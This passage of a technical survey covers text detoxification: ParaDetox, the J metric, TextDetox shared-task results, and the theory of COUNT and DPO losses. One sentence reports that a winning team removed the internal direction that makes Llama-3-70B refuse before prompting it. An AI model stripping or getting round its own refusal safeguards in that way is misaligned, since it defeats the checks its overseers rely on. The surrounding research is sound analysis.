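Unlike CondBERT and ParaGeDi, which did not learn from toxic-rewritten pairs, Logacheva and colleagues' BART model was trained on them. BART is a sequence-to-sequence model, meaning it generates one text from another. Without further training, it almost always copies its input. Most words of a human rewrite also occur in the toxic sentence, so the model mainly has to learn which words not to copy. After training, BART rewrote one toxic sentence as "Your types of examples are not good", which keeps the criticism and drops the insult.

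A large language model can detoxify text from an instruction, usually with a few example pairs in the prompt, but it may reword more than necessary or refuse. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct five examples and the 671 test sentences from ParaDetox, and it refused 213 of them. One of the five examples also changes the meaning of the original, turning a complaint that the Catholic Church welcomes rapists more readily than married gay people into "The church is full of unrighteous people".

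Yu and colleagues' own system uses reinforcement learning. They first trained a language model on a filtered fifth of the ParaDetox pairs. The model then wrote several candidate rewrites for each toxic sentence, and each candidate $o$ for a sentence $s$ received a reward:

$$R(s,o) = \lambda \cdot \text{NonToxic}(o) + \text{Sim}(s,o)$$

NonToxic is a classifier's probability that the candidate is harmless, Sim measures how similar in meaning the two texts are, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between these terms. Training makes candidates more probable if they scored above the average for their sentence and less probable if they scored below it. A penalty keeps the model close to where it started. This second stage needs no human rewrites. For the sentence about idiotic examples, "not good" should easily beat an unchanged copy, which would have a low NonToxic score. Whether it would beat "weird"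 depends on how finely the similarity model distinguishes the two.

### The J score

Most trials score three properties of the output. Style accuracy (STA) is the share of outputs that a toxicity classifier labels non-toxic. For content similarity (SIM), a model turns the original and the output into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical texts. Fluency (FL), in the 2022 trial, is the share of outputs that another classifier accepts as well-formed English. The joint score J multiplies the three for each of the $n$ outputs and takes the average:

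$$J = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{STA}(y_i)\cdot \text{SIM}(x_i, y_i)\cdot \text{FL}(y_i)$$

Suppose that "Your types of examples are not good" passes the toxicity and fluency classifiers and has a similarity of 0.80 (an invented figure). Its J is 1 × 0.80 × 1 = 0.80. An unchanged copy has a similarity of 1 but fails on toxicity, so its J is 0. The deletion output, "your types of examples are.", keeps five of the original's six words and might have a similarity of 0.85. Its J is 0 if the fluency classifier rejects the unfinished sentence, but 0.85 if the classifier passes it, which is higher than the score of the better rewrite.

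SIM compares the output with the toxic original, so a system loses points for rewording even when the rewording is good. On the ParaDetox test set, the human rewrites score 0.77 on SIM, while deletion scores 0.93. The human rewrites also have a lower J (0.66) than BART's outputs (0.68).

### The 2022 ParaDetox trial

After scoring the systems automatically, Logacheva and colleagues had six language-technology researchers rate the outputs for 200 test sentences. Each output had three raters, who judged whether it was non-toxic, kept the original meaning and was fluent. The human joint score is the share of outputs that met all three criteria.

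| System | Automatic J | Non-toxic (human) | Same meaning (human) | Fluent (human) | All three (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.46 | 0.785 | 0.445 | 0.365 | 0.21 |
| CondBERT | 0.62 | 0.935 | 0.250 | 0.615 | 0.15 |
| ParaGeDi | 0.62 | 0.930 | 0.415 | 0.870 | 0.37 |
| BART, mined ParaNMT pairs | 0.55 | 0.750 | 0.705 | 0.960 | 0.50 |
| BART, ParaDetox pairs | 0.68 | 0.830 | 0.925 | 0.960 | 0.76 |

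The automatic and human joint scores hardly correlated. CondBERT and ParaGeDi tied on automatic J, but people accepted more than twice as many of ParaGeDi's outputs. The paper says that deletion ranked last with the human judges, but in its reported results CondBERT ranked lower because it often replaced an insult with something irrelevant. Of the three automatic measures, only fluency agreed closely with the human ratings (a correlation of 0.89).

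In human ratings, BART trained on ParaDetox kept the meaning in 92.5% of cases, far more than any system trained without pairs. But raters found 83% of its outputs non-toxic, compared with about 93% for CondBERT and ParaGeDi, which relied on separate sets of toxic and neutral text. So the pairs seem to have helped BART mainly to keep the rest of the message and find a fitting substitute for the toxic part.

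Training on about 1,000 pairs gave BART most of its gain in automatic scores. Its J was 0.01 before training, 0.62 after 1,000 pairs and 0.68 after the full set. Because BART improved so quickly, what it learned was probably either simple or something it could already largely do. Replacing familiar insults would be both. Logacheva and colleagues caution that they measured this only with automatic scores.

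### TextDetox 2024 and the deletion baseline

The trial by Logacheva and colleagues covered one language and models that are now old. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest later comparison with human ratings, the 2024 TextDetox shared task. Seventeen teams entered the final round, and crowd workers rated the outputs of these teams and three baselines for 100 sentences in each of nine languages.

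The workers saw the original and the rewrite in random order and chose the more offensive one. The rewrite scored 1 if they chose the original, 0.5 if they chose neither and 0 if they chose the rewrite. They also judged whether the two texts meant much the same. The rewrite only had to be as fluent as the original. An exact copy of the toxic text should therefore score about 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, a useful baseline for the results.

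The winner, SomethingAwful, averaged 0.774, compared with 0.851 for the human rewrites. It removed the internal direction that makes Llama-3-70B refuse, then prompted the model with ten examples. For Amharic, it used a smaller model trained on pairs. Team SmurfCat, which came second with 0.741, trained mT0-XL, a multilingual sequence-to-sequence model, on pairs and then applied ORPO, a preference-training method related to DPO.

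Deletion averaged 0.560 and came 12th of the 20 systems, just ahead of mT5-XL (0.541), a multilingual model that the organisers had trained on 400 pairs per language. Deletion's results vary a lot by language, though, and for different reasons.

| Language | Less toxic | Same meaning | Fluent | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Arabic | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
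| Russian | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Ukrainian | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Spanish | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Hindi | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Amharic | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| German | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.57 |

In English, deletion removed the most toxicity but also lost the most meaning, and it ranked last of all 20 systems. In German, Chinese, Hindi and Amharic, it kept nearly all the meaning but did not remove enough toxicity. The German word list has 247 entries and the Hindi list 133, compared with 3,390 for English, so the program probably left many German and Hindi sentences unchanged. The Chinese list is longer than the English one, so short lists can't fully explain the failures. Deletion's average score of 0.560 is not much better than the 0.5 expected for leaving every sentence unchanged.

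Human raters and automatic scores ranked the English systems differently. Raters put a system from the team "cake" first, which prompted Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, with a few examples. They gave it 0.91 and deletion 0.47, but deletion led on automatic J, 0.45 to 0.41. The 2024 version of J measured fluency by counting the character sequences that an output shared with one human rewrite. Kimi's freer wording lost points on that measure and on similarity to the original.

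The toxicity classifier was also unreliable in Chinese and Hindi. It gave the human-written rewrites an average style accuracy of 0.27 in Chinese and 0.37 in Hindi, while raters gave them 0.96 and 0.98. The raters applied an easier test, because they judged whether a rewrite was less offensive than the original, and such a rewrite can still be toxic. This difference is unlikely to explain so large a gap, since native speakers wrote the rewrites to be harmless.

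### How well automatic scores match human ratings

Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, used the 2024 human ratings of 16,600 input-output pairs to test the metrics. For each language, they calculated how closely each metric's ranking of the outputs matched the human ranking.

ChrF, the character-overlap measure used to score fluency in 2024, had near-zero correlation with human fluency ratings in Arabic, German, Chinese, English and Ukrainian. COMET models, which are neural metrics from machine translation, did better. They compare the input, the output and a human reference, but their correlation with human ratings still ranged from weak in German and Hindi to moderate in Amharic and Russian.

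Protasov and colleagues also proposed changes to the other two scores. Their version of content similarity compares the output with both the toxic input and the human rewrite:

$$\text{SIM} = w_1 \cos(v_{\text{input}}, v_{\text{output}}) + w_2 \cos(v_{\text{output}}, v_{\text{reference}}), \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

This reduces the penalty for good rewording, provided it resembles the human writer's. The new toxicity score is 0 if the output is more toxic than the input and 1 if it is at least as neutral as the human rewrite. Between those limits, the score depends on the classifier's probability. Overall, the researchers report that the new scores correlate significantly better with human judgements than the older ones did.

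The changes make J a better guide, but the toxicity score still comes from a classifier. If that classifier responds mainly to certain words, comparing its scores for three texts won't change that.

### TextDetox 2025 and languages without pairs

The 2025 task used a version of J revised along these lines. According to Dementieva and colleagues, the teams had training pairs for the previous year's nine languages but none for six new ones, so the organisers could measure how well detoxification transfers to new languages.

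*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Dang and D'Elia, 2025) describes the system with the highest average in both groups. Dang and D'Elia fine-tuned Google's open 12-billion-parameter model, Gemma 3, on the 3,600 human-written pairs, translations of those pairs into the six new languages, and rewrites by an earlier version of their own model. For each test sentence, the prompt included three similar examples and the offensive words found using a word list.

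| System | Nine languages with pairs | Six languages without pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.854 | 0.847 |
| Gemma 3 (Dang and D'Elia) | 0.685 | 0.643 |
| mT0, trained on the nine languages | 0.675 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.637 | 0.579 |
| Deletion | 0.536 | 0.510 |
| Unchanged copy of the toxic text | 0.475 | 0.482 |

The human rewrites have an advantage here because the revised scores use them as the reference. The last row matters more because it shows that a system that does nothing gets 0.475, only 0.21 below the best system. Deletion covers more than a quarter of that distance. An exact copy can't be more toxic than its input, so it escapes the penalty, and it loses little on the other two scores. In Amharic, copying scored 0.461 and the winning Gemma system 0.446. Gemma's lower score may be partly fair, since Dang and D'Elia read a sample of its outputs and found that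 about 30% of the Amharic ones were ungrammatical or meaningless.

Deletion ranked 26th in the languages with pairs and 21st in those without. Many more teams beat it than in 2024, but the organisers based these rankings on a language model trained on earlier human ratings of toxicity and meaning, rather than on new human ratings. In the nine languages with pairs, copying scored 0.432, deletion 0.558 and the best system 0.812. That system, from the team MetaDetox, prompted the language model DeepSeek to write several versions and picked one by similarity and toxicity. The trained judge separates systems better than the automatic J, but it inherits the leniency of the question raters answered in 2024, which was whether a rewrite was less offensive than the original.

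The transfer results are harder to explain by memorised words. mT0 was trained without French detoxification pairs, yet it scored 0.760 in French, compared with 0.518 for deletion and 0.447 for copying. It must have connected the edits in its training pairs with French vocabulary from its earlier multilingual training. The learned rule therefore extends beyond particular strings, but it may still apply only to offensive words, since a model could transfer the edits by treating French insults like their English or Spanish equivalents.

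Transfer was poor in languages the model handled less well. In Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, deletion scored 0.573, beating the winning Gemma system (0.556) and GPT-4 (0.468). The best Tatar result, 0.617, came from a team that combined mT0 with replacement of listed words.

### Deletion against newer models in Tatar

*The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (Alimova, Monogov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Tatar comparison with newer general-purpose models, which have since been replaced by later releases. On the 600 sentences from the shared task, deletion scored a J of 0.579. GPT-5 Chat (0.539) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.562) scored lower, while Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.636) scored higher.

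GPT-5 scored lower on J than deleting listed words because its similarity was only 0.734, compared with 0.896 for deletion. This outweighed its higher style accuracy, which was 0.900 compared with 0.777. Alimova and colleagues conclude that the large models changed the text too much, perhaps because they don't know Tatar slang well. That is plausible, but their study has no human ratings, and in the 2024 English results, a system lost to deletion on J but easily beat it in human ratings.

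On a second set of 701 sentences, which the researchers collected themselves, the order reversed. GPT-5 scored 0.642 and Claude 0.660, while deletion stayed at 0.585. The annotators had rated about 43% of these sentences as only moderately toxic, and the paper describes most of that group as implicit or indirect. Deletion's score didn't fall, although a word list might be expected to do badly on such sentences. Differences in the reference rewrites could explain part of the rise in the large models' scores. The new set allows two spellings of many rewrites, one with only Russian letters and one with the Tatar alphabet.

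The study also fine-tuned a version of mT0 on pairs from one language at a time and tested it on the new Tatar set. Tatar pairs gave a J of 0.560, French pairs 0.557, Russian pairs 0.490 and English pairs 0.479. Shared swear words can't be the main reason for these differences, because Tatar speakers borrow many Russian obscenities, yet Russian pairs scored lower than pairs from French, which is unrelated to Tatar. Alimova and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier training favoured French.

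### Systems that optimise the score

Tatoxa, the researchers' own system, has the best automatic score in Tatar, 0.695. It writes 180 versions of each sentence and keeps the one with the best combination of neutrality and similarity. It measures these with the same kinds of classifier and similarity model that later grade the output. Some of its lead therefore comes from choosing versions that suit the automatic scoring, and only human ratings could show how much.

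Systems commonly use automatic scoring models to select their outputs. In 2024, SmurfCat selected its outputs with the toxicity and similarity models. It ranked first in the automatic evaluation and second with human raters, so this selection method didn't ruin its rewrites. SomethingAwful ranked sixth in the automatic evaluation but first with human raters. Dang and D'Elia generated three candidates and kept the one with the highest J score.

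Reinforcement learning uses the scores as a reward during training. Yu and colleagues' best model reached a J of 0.696 on ParaDetox, compared with 0.678 for BART trained on all the pairs and 0.654 for the human rewrites. The model did slightly better than the human writers on toxicity and fluency, but most of its lead came from similarity to the toxic original, where it scored 0.82 and they scored 0.77. The study used different models for the reward and the final grading, which is better than using the same ones, but it had no human raters.

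The pairs still mattered in that experiment. When Yu and colleagues skipped the first stage and applied reinforcement learning to Llama directly, J fell to 0.527, and the model refused 99 of the 671 test sentences. On unfamiliar text from the DetoxLLM corpus, the Llama version scored 0.513, compared with 0.445 for the same model trained on all the ParaDetox pairs without reinforcement learning.

In *nikita.sushko at TextDetox CLEF 2025*, Voronin, Moskovsky and Sushko (2025) used a lexicon to label each token in their training texts as toxic or neutral, and trained mT0 to predict these labels while it learned to rewrite. Adding this task raised style accuracy in Russian from 0.59 to 0.87 and lowered similarity from 0.81 to 0.76. The product of the two rose from 0.45 to 0.65. Scores in French and Spanish also improved.

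The gain disappeared when Voronin and colleagues trained on all 15 languages, where average J was 0.477 without the extra task and 0.473 with it. They suspect that incomplete word lists in some languages produced bad labels.

### What a good score proves

Good systems do more than delete words. In English, deletion did badly in both 2022 and 2024 when human raters checked whether the meaning was preserved. But a system can pass every check by replacing each offensive word with a neutral one that suits the sentence. Logacheva and colleagues give the example of a complaint that the economies of Venezuela and Iraq are "still sh*t". CondBERT wrote that they "still exist today", and BART wrote that they "are still bad". Producing BART's version requires knowing what the swear word means in this context, but not whether the sentence harms anyone, which it hardly does.

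The test sets rarely require a judgement about harm. Dang and D'Elia point out that the 2025 competition limited toxicity to obscene or offensive vocabulary in sentences that also have some neutral content, and excluded sarcasm and coded hate speech. A claim such as the one about feminists as mothers has no acceptable rewrite, so it can't be a test item with a reference answer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their model handles implicit toxicity poorly, which they attribute to a shortage of such examples in the training data.

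The scoring also treats harmless sentences with swear words as toxic. A model that distinguishes swearing from harm might leave "dude ham sandwich is the good sh*t" unchanged. Under the 2022 scoring, it would then get a J of 0 if the toxicity classifier flagged the obscenity. A model that had learned only to remove swear words would do better on this kind of text.

Outputs that remain insulting can also score well. Dang and D'Elia read 150 outputs per language and found that their system often replaced a strong insult with a milder one. In French it changed "salopes" (sluts) to "idiots", and in Italian it changed "coglioni", a vulgar word for fools, to "idioti". Raters who must pick the more offensive text would presumably pick the original in both cases, so the rewrites would get full marks on the toxicity measure.

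In one Spanish output, the system made the opposite mistake. The original post begins "Mi perra", and the writer complains that she took a soft toy just when the writer had got up to play. "Perra" means a female dog and is also an insult for a woman. The writer seems to mean a pet, but the system changed "perra" to "novia" (girlfriend). Dang and D'Elia list this output because the system left in the vulgar Chilean-style phrase "vale pico", rather than for this change.

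## Theory of what a loss function can learn from a pair

The loss function, the quantity that training reduces, sets some limits on what a rewriting system can learn from its pairs before training begins. Test scores don't establish what the system learned. If two explanations of the same pairs give the same loss, the pairs provide no basis for learning one rather than the other.

### Likelihood training and copying

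A rewriting system such as BART writes its output one token at a time. Given a toxic text $x$ and a human rewrite $y$ of $n$ tokens, likelihood training minimises

$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<k}$ for the tokens of the rewrite before position $k$. Each token contributes one term, which is small if the model gives that token a high probability. Because ParaDetox rewrites change so little, most of the terms reward copying.

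However, tokens contribute different amounts to the loss. Suppose a rewrite has ten tokens, and the model gives nine copied tokens a probability of 0.99 each and the one new word 0.05. The copied tokens add 0.09 to the loss and the new word adds 3.00, so the new word dominates the loss until the model can predict it. Likelihood training also discourages toxic words, but only indirectly. Probabilities at each position add up to 1, so raising the new word's probability lowers those of its competitors, including the insult it replaces.

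BART tends to copy its input because it was originally trained to reconstruct text. *COUNT* (Pour, Farinneya and colleagues, 2023) shows that this tendency can persist after training on pairs. In five of the eight examples it gives to illustrate the problem, the trained model changed only spacing or punctuation. One was "thank you, for acknowledging your own stupidity!" Three of the five contained plain obscenities.

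### Contrasting the rewrite with the original

Unlikelihood training adds a direct penalty for unwanted output. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), the penalty applies to single tokens and equals $-\log(1-p)$ for an unwanted token with probability $p$. Pour and colleagues tried the same penalty on a copy of the whole toxic text:

$$L_{\text{UT}} = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(x \mid x)\big)$$

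Here $p_\theta(x \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, given the toxic text, reproduces it exactly. The penalty covers the harmless words as well as the insult, so the model can lower the penalty by making the harmless words less likely. But the likelihood loss rewards the model for keeping those words, so the two objectives conflict.

Their own loss, COUNT (short for contrastive unlikelihood), compares the copy with the rewrite:

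$$L_{\text{COUNT}} = -\log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x) + p_\theta(x \mid x)}$$

To explain its effect, they split each probability into two factors. The shared content has probability $p_c$ in both texts, the new wording has probability $p_n$, and the toxic wording has probability $p_t$. The shared factor then cancels:

$$L_{\text{COUNT}} = -\log \frac{p_c\, p_n}{p_c\, p_n + p_c\, p_t} = -\log \frac{p_n}{p_n + p_t}$$

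Suppose $p_c$ is 0.5, $p_t$ is 0.6 and $p_n$ is 0.1. The unlikelihood penalty is $-\log(1-0.30)$, or 0.36. If the model halves $p_c$, the penalty falls to 0.16, even though the insult is still six times as likely as its replacement. The COUNT loss is 1.95 in both cases and falls only if the insult becomes less likely relative to its replacement.

Pour and colleagues added this term to the likelihood loss and chose its weight using validation data. They compared the three losses by training BART on ParaDetox and on APPDIA, the smaller corpus with expert rewrites.

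| Training loss | ParaDetox: style accuracy | ParaDetox: J | APPDIA: style accuracy | APPDIA: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Likelihood and unlikelihood | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Likelihood and COUNT | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

COUNT helped most on APPDIA, where the likelihood model left more toxicity, but an earlier model, T5, scored higher there, with a J of 0.70. The comparison also relies on automatic scores, which miss some bad rewrites. The COUNT model rewrote "What a f***ing loser" as "What a person", which removes the insult but has no clear point.

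In a more encouraging example, the original text insults someone and hopes that the person "gets shot". The likelihood model removed the insult but kept the wish, while the COUNT model changed "shot" to "caught". The COUNT model may have learned that wishing for a shooting is harmful, or only to avoid the word "shot", since ParaDetox workers often softened words about death. Either lesson would lower the loss on such pairs.

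### The DPO loss and its gradient

The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. With it, the COUNT loss becomes $-\log \sigma\big(\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_\theta(x \mid x)\big)$. DPO has the same form, but adds a reference model and a scale factor. For one preference pair, its loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

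In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ is the preferred answer and $y^-$ is the dispreferred one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, which has parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the frozen copy. The positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly the method discourages departures from that copy. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

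*Direct Preference Optimization* derives this loss from the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the probability of preferring one answer to another is the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards. DPO uses $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ as the reward. The predicted preferences depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them.

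Let $m$ be the difference between the two log-ratios before multiplication by $\beta$. The loss is then $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$. Training usually starts with two identical models, so $m$ is 0 and every pair has a loss of $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, an $m$ of 10 gives a loss of $-\log \sigma(1)$, or 0.313. The probability of the preferred answer relative to the dispreferred one has then grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The loss is the same whether the preferred answer became more likely by that factor while the probability of the other did not change, or both became less likely, the preferred one by a factor of $e^{20}$ and the other by $e^{30}$.

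The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest, and training moves the other way. For one pair, it is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta m)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets raises the probability of the preferred answer, and the second lowers the probability of the dispreferred answer. The weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ reduces both effects as the margin $m$ grows. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.50 for a margin of 0 and 0.27 for a margin of 10. In the *Direct Preference Optimization* experiments, a version without this weight could make the model's output degenerate.

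### Which words cancel

As in likelihood training, the log-probability of an answer is a sum with one term for each token. If the preferred answer is "Some people no longer believe in it" and the dispreferred one is "Some idiots no longer believe in it", both begin with "Some", which the model predicts from the prompt alone. The two terms for "Some" are therefore identical and cancel exactly in the loss and in the gradient. In any pair, the same is true of every token before the first difference.

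The next word supplies the intended contrast between "people" and "idiots". The words after it are again identical in both answers, but their contexts now differ. For "believe", the brackets in the gradient contain

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{believe} \mid x, \text{Some people no longer}) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{believe} \mid x, \text{Some idiots no longer})$$

DPO therefore pushes the probability of "believe" up after "people" and down after "idiots". The two pushes nearly cancel if the network represents the two contexts almost identically. Otherwise, the model also learns to avoid an ordinary continuation once it has written an insult. The COUNT derivation assumes that the shared content has the same probability in both texts, which is exact before the first difference and approximate after it.

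A trivial edit can end the exact cancellation early. Capitalization has nothing to do with toxicity, but if a rewriter also corrects "delete" to "Delete" at the start of the text, the two versions differ from their first token and none of their shared words cancel exactly.

### What the pairs can identify

Even perfect cancellation would remove only what the two texts share. Lexical cues and harm often differ together, and a small model shows why that is a problem. The model is a simplified illustration, not a published result. It gives each text $t$ a penalty

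$$s(t) = a\,c(t) + b\,h(t)$$

where $c(t)$ is 1 if the text contains a lexical cue and 0 otherwise, and $h(t)$ is 1 if the text is harmful and 0 otherwise. Training sets the weights $a$ and $b$. The model prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma\big(s(y^-) - s(y^+)\big)$.

If the toxic text has both features and the rewrite has neither, their penalties differ by $a+b$. A model with $a=4$ and $b=0$ penalizes only words, and one with $a=0$ and $b=4$ penalizes only harm. Both assign a probability of 0.98 to the rewrite being preferred and have a loss of 0.018. More pairs of this kind can't distinguish the two models, because the data constrain only the sum.

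If only the wording changes, the difference is $a$, and the pair contains no information about $b$. This happens when a rewrite removes an obscenity from praise of a ham sandwich, or removes a slur but keeps a harmful claim. Training a model to prefer the rewrite then teaches it to penalise the cue.

Two other kinds of pair can separate the weights.

| What changes | Example | Difference in penalty | Label | What the label favours |
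|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue and harm | An abusive insult and a civil reply | $a+b$ | Rewrite preferred | A positive sum |
| Cue only | Praise of a sandwich with and without an obscenity | $a$ | Rewrite preferred | A positive $a$ |
| Harm only | "Women are not as smart as men" and "Women are as smart as men" | $b$ | Harmless text preferred | A positive $b$ |
| Cue only | The same two sentences about the sandwich | $a$ | Tie | $a = 0$ |

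The harm-only pair shows that a text can be bad without a cue, and the tie shows that a cue alone doesn't make a text bad. These are the two middle rows of the test for separating harm from wording. A corpus of faithful rewrites will rarely contain the harm-only pair, because the two sentences in that pair make opposite claims. It won't contain the tie either if the instructions require removing every obscenity. Calling the sandwich sentences a tie is also a choice about the target, since a developer who wants polite language may reasonably prefer the version without the obscenity.

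Standard DPO has no label for a tie, but *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) modifies it to allow one. In the two-feature model, a simpler approach is to include the pair twice, once in each order. The combined loss, $-\log\sigma(a)-\log\sigma(-a)$, is smallest at $a=0$.

When the pairs fix only the sum, training determines how it is split between the weights. Suppose the cue is easier to detect, so that $c(t)$ is 3 in texts with a cue while $h(t)$ is still 1 in harmful texts. If both weights start at 0, each gradient step changes $a$ three times as much as $b$. The cue then contributes $3a$, or $9b$, to the difference in penalty, and harm contributes $b$. If the total difference is 4, a harmful text without a cue gets a penalty of 0.4, while a harmless text with a cue gets 3.6. Such a model would rank every training pair correctly but base its penalties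 for new texts mostly on the cue.

The same arithmetic gives harm the larger weight if the network already represents it more strongly than the cue. This is plausible, given how well Llama separated toxic from benign statements before Zhang and colleagues trained it. Real pairs also differ in length, spelling and formality, and each difference adds another weight that the pairs may not separate from the rest.

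### Why DPO may rely more on words

A model can learn different things from the same pairs depending on how it computes its reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of reward model that used the same data, loss function and starting language model. An explicit reward model calculates a score from the network's hidden representation of the whole answer, a list of numbers that partly encodes the answer's meaning. An implicit reward model uses DPO's formula, $\hat r$, which depends on the probabilities of the particular tokens in the answer.

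Razin and colleagues calculated how one training step on a pair changes the reward of another answer. For an explicit reward model, the reward rises if that answer's representation is closer to the preferred answer's than to the dispreferred one's. For an implicit reward model, the change also depends on which tokens the answers share. Raising the probability of one word at a position lowers the probability of other words that fit there, so raising the reward of one answer can lower the reward of a paraphrase.

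They tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agree and four that disagree, and trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreement. The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so training on the original words had taught the implicit models to rank the paraphrases backwards.

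The gap was much smaller on ordinary chat data. After training on UltraFeedback, a large collection of preference pairs, explicit models ranked 66.5% of paraphrased or translated pairs correctly and implicit models 60.2%. But on mathematics and code, which differed more from the training data, implicit models ranked 72.0% correctly and explicit models 62.1%. None of these tests involved toxicity, but if the result for paraphrases carries over, DPO would be more likely than an explicit reward model to learn particular insults from toxic-rewritten pairs.

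Ranking accuracy is also a poor guide to what the underlying language model will write. In another experiment, implicit reward models learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The models ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly but generated no correct routes.

### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, so the loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, and describes it as benign if the probability moves to equally good answers and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

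The simplest experiment used one prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and two one-word answers. The model went through a short round of supervised training on the preferred words, then DPO on that single prompt. The experiment was repeated ten times with different prompts. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell on average from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In Gemma-2B, another small model, "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44, and "yes" and "Yeah" gained.

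Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" caused the largest fall, lowering the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03. This fall was benign because the probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes".

A preference for "No" over "Never" can raise the probability of "Yes" because of how the model scores tokens. The network turns the prompt and any text so far into a hidden embedding $h$. Each token $z$ has an unembedding vector $W_z$, and its score is the inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$, which is larger the better the two vectors align. The model converts these scores into probabilities. DPO pushes $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. Whatever the two unembeddings share, perhaps including that both words are negative, cancels in the subtraction.

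Suppose, for example, that $W_{\text{No}}$ is $(1,1)$, $W_{\text{Never}}$ is $(1,-1)$ and $W_{\text{Yes}}$ is $(-1,2)$. The first coordinate represents negation, and it cancels in the difference $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}} = (0,2)$. Moving $h$ by a quarter of this difference raises the score of "No" by 0.5, lowers that of "Never" by 0.5 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the three words had probabilities of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, they now have 0.53, 0.03 and 0.44. "No" has become more likely relative to "Never" but less likely overall, because the score of "Yes" rose more.

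Razin and colleagues measured the vectors for "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B. The difference between the two vectors had a component of length 0.16 along the direction of "No" and a component of length 3.14 perpendicular to it. Most of the training update was therefore unrelated to making "No" more likely.

### The CHES score

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at each position also matter. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score measures how similar the two answers in a pair are to a given model:

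$$\text{CHES}_x(y^+,y^-) = \Big\langle \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,y^+_{<k}},\ \sum_{k'=1}^{|y^-|} h_{x,y^-_{<k'}} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k=1}^{|y^+|} h_{x,y^+_{<k}} \Big\|^2$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $h_{x,y_{<k}}$ is the hidden embedding just before its $k$-th token. The score is the inner product of the two answers' summed embeddings, minus the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. It is 0 if the two sums are equal and negative if they are at right angles. It can be positive, for instance, when the dispreferred answer is longer and its sum points in a similar direction.

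Razin and colleagues tested the CHES score by training models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. At low scores, the log-probability of the preferred answers rose. At higher scores it fell, and it fell further as the score increased. The number of edits between the two answers did not predict these falls.

Toxic-rewritten pairs may have high CHES scores because their two texts share most of their words. The toxic text is also longer on average in ParaDetox, and high-scoring pairs in UltraFeedback often had a longer dispreferred answer. This is an inference, since Razin and colleagues didn't score such pairs. Their negative result for the number of edits isn't strong evidence against this inference, because the data sets they used pair separately written answers and probably contain few one-word edits.

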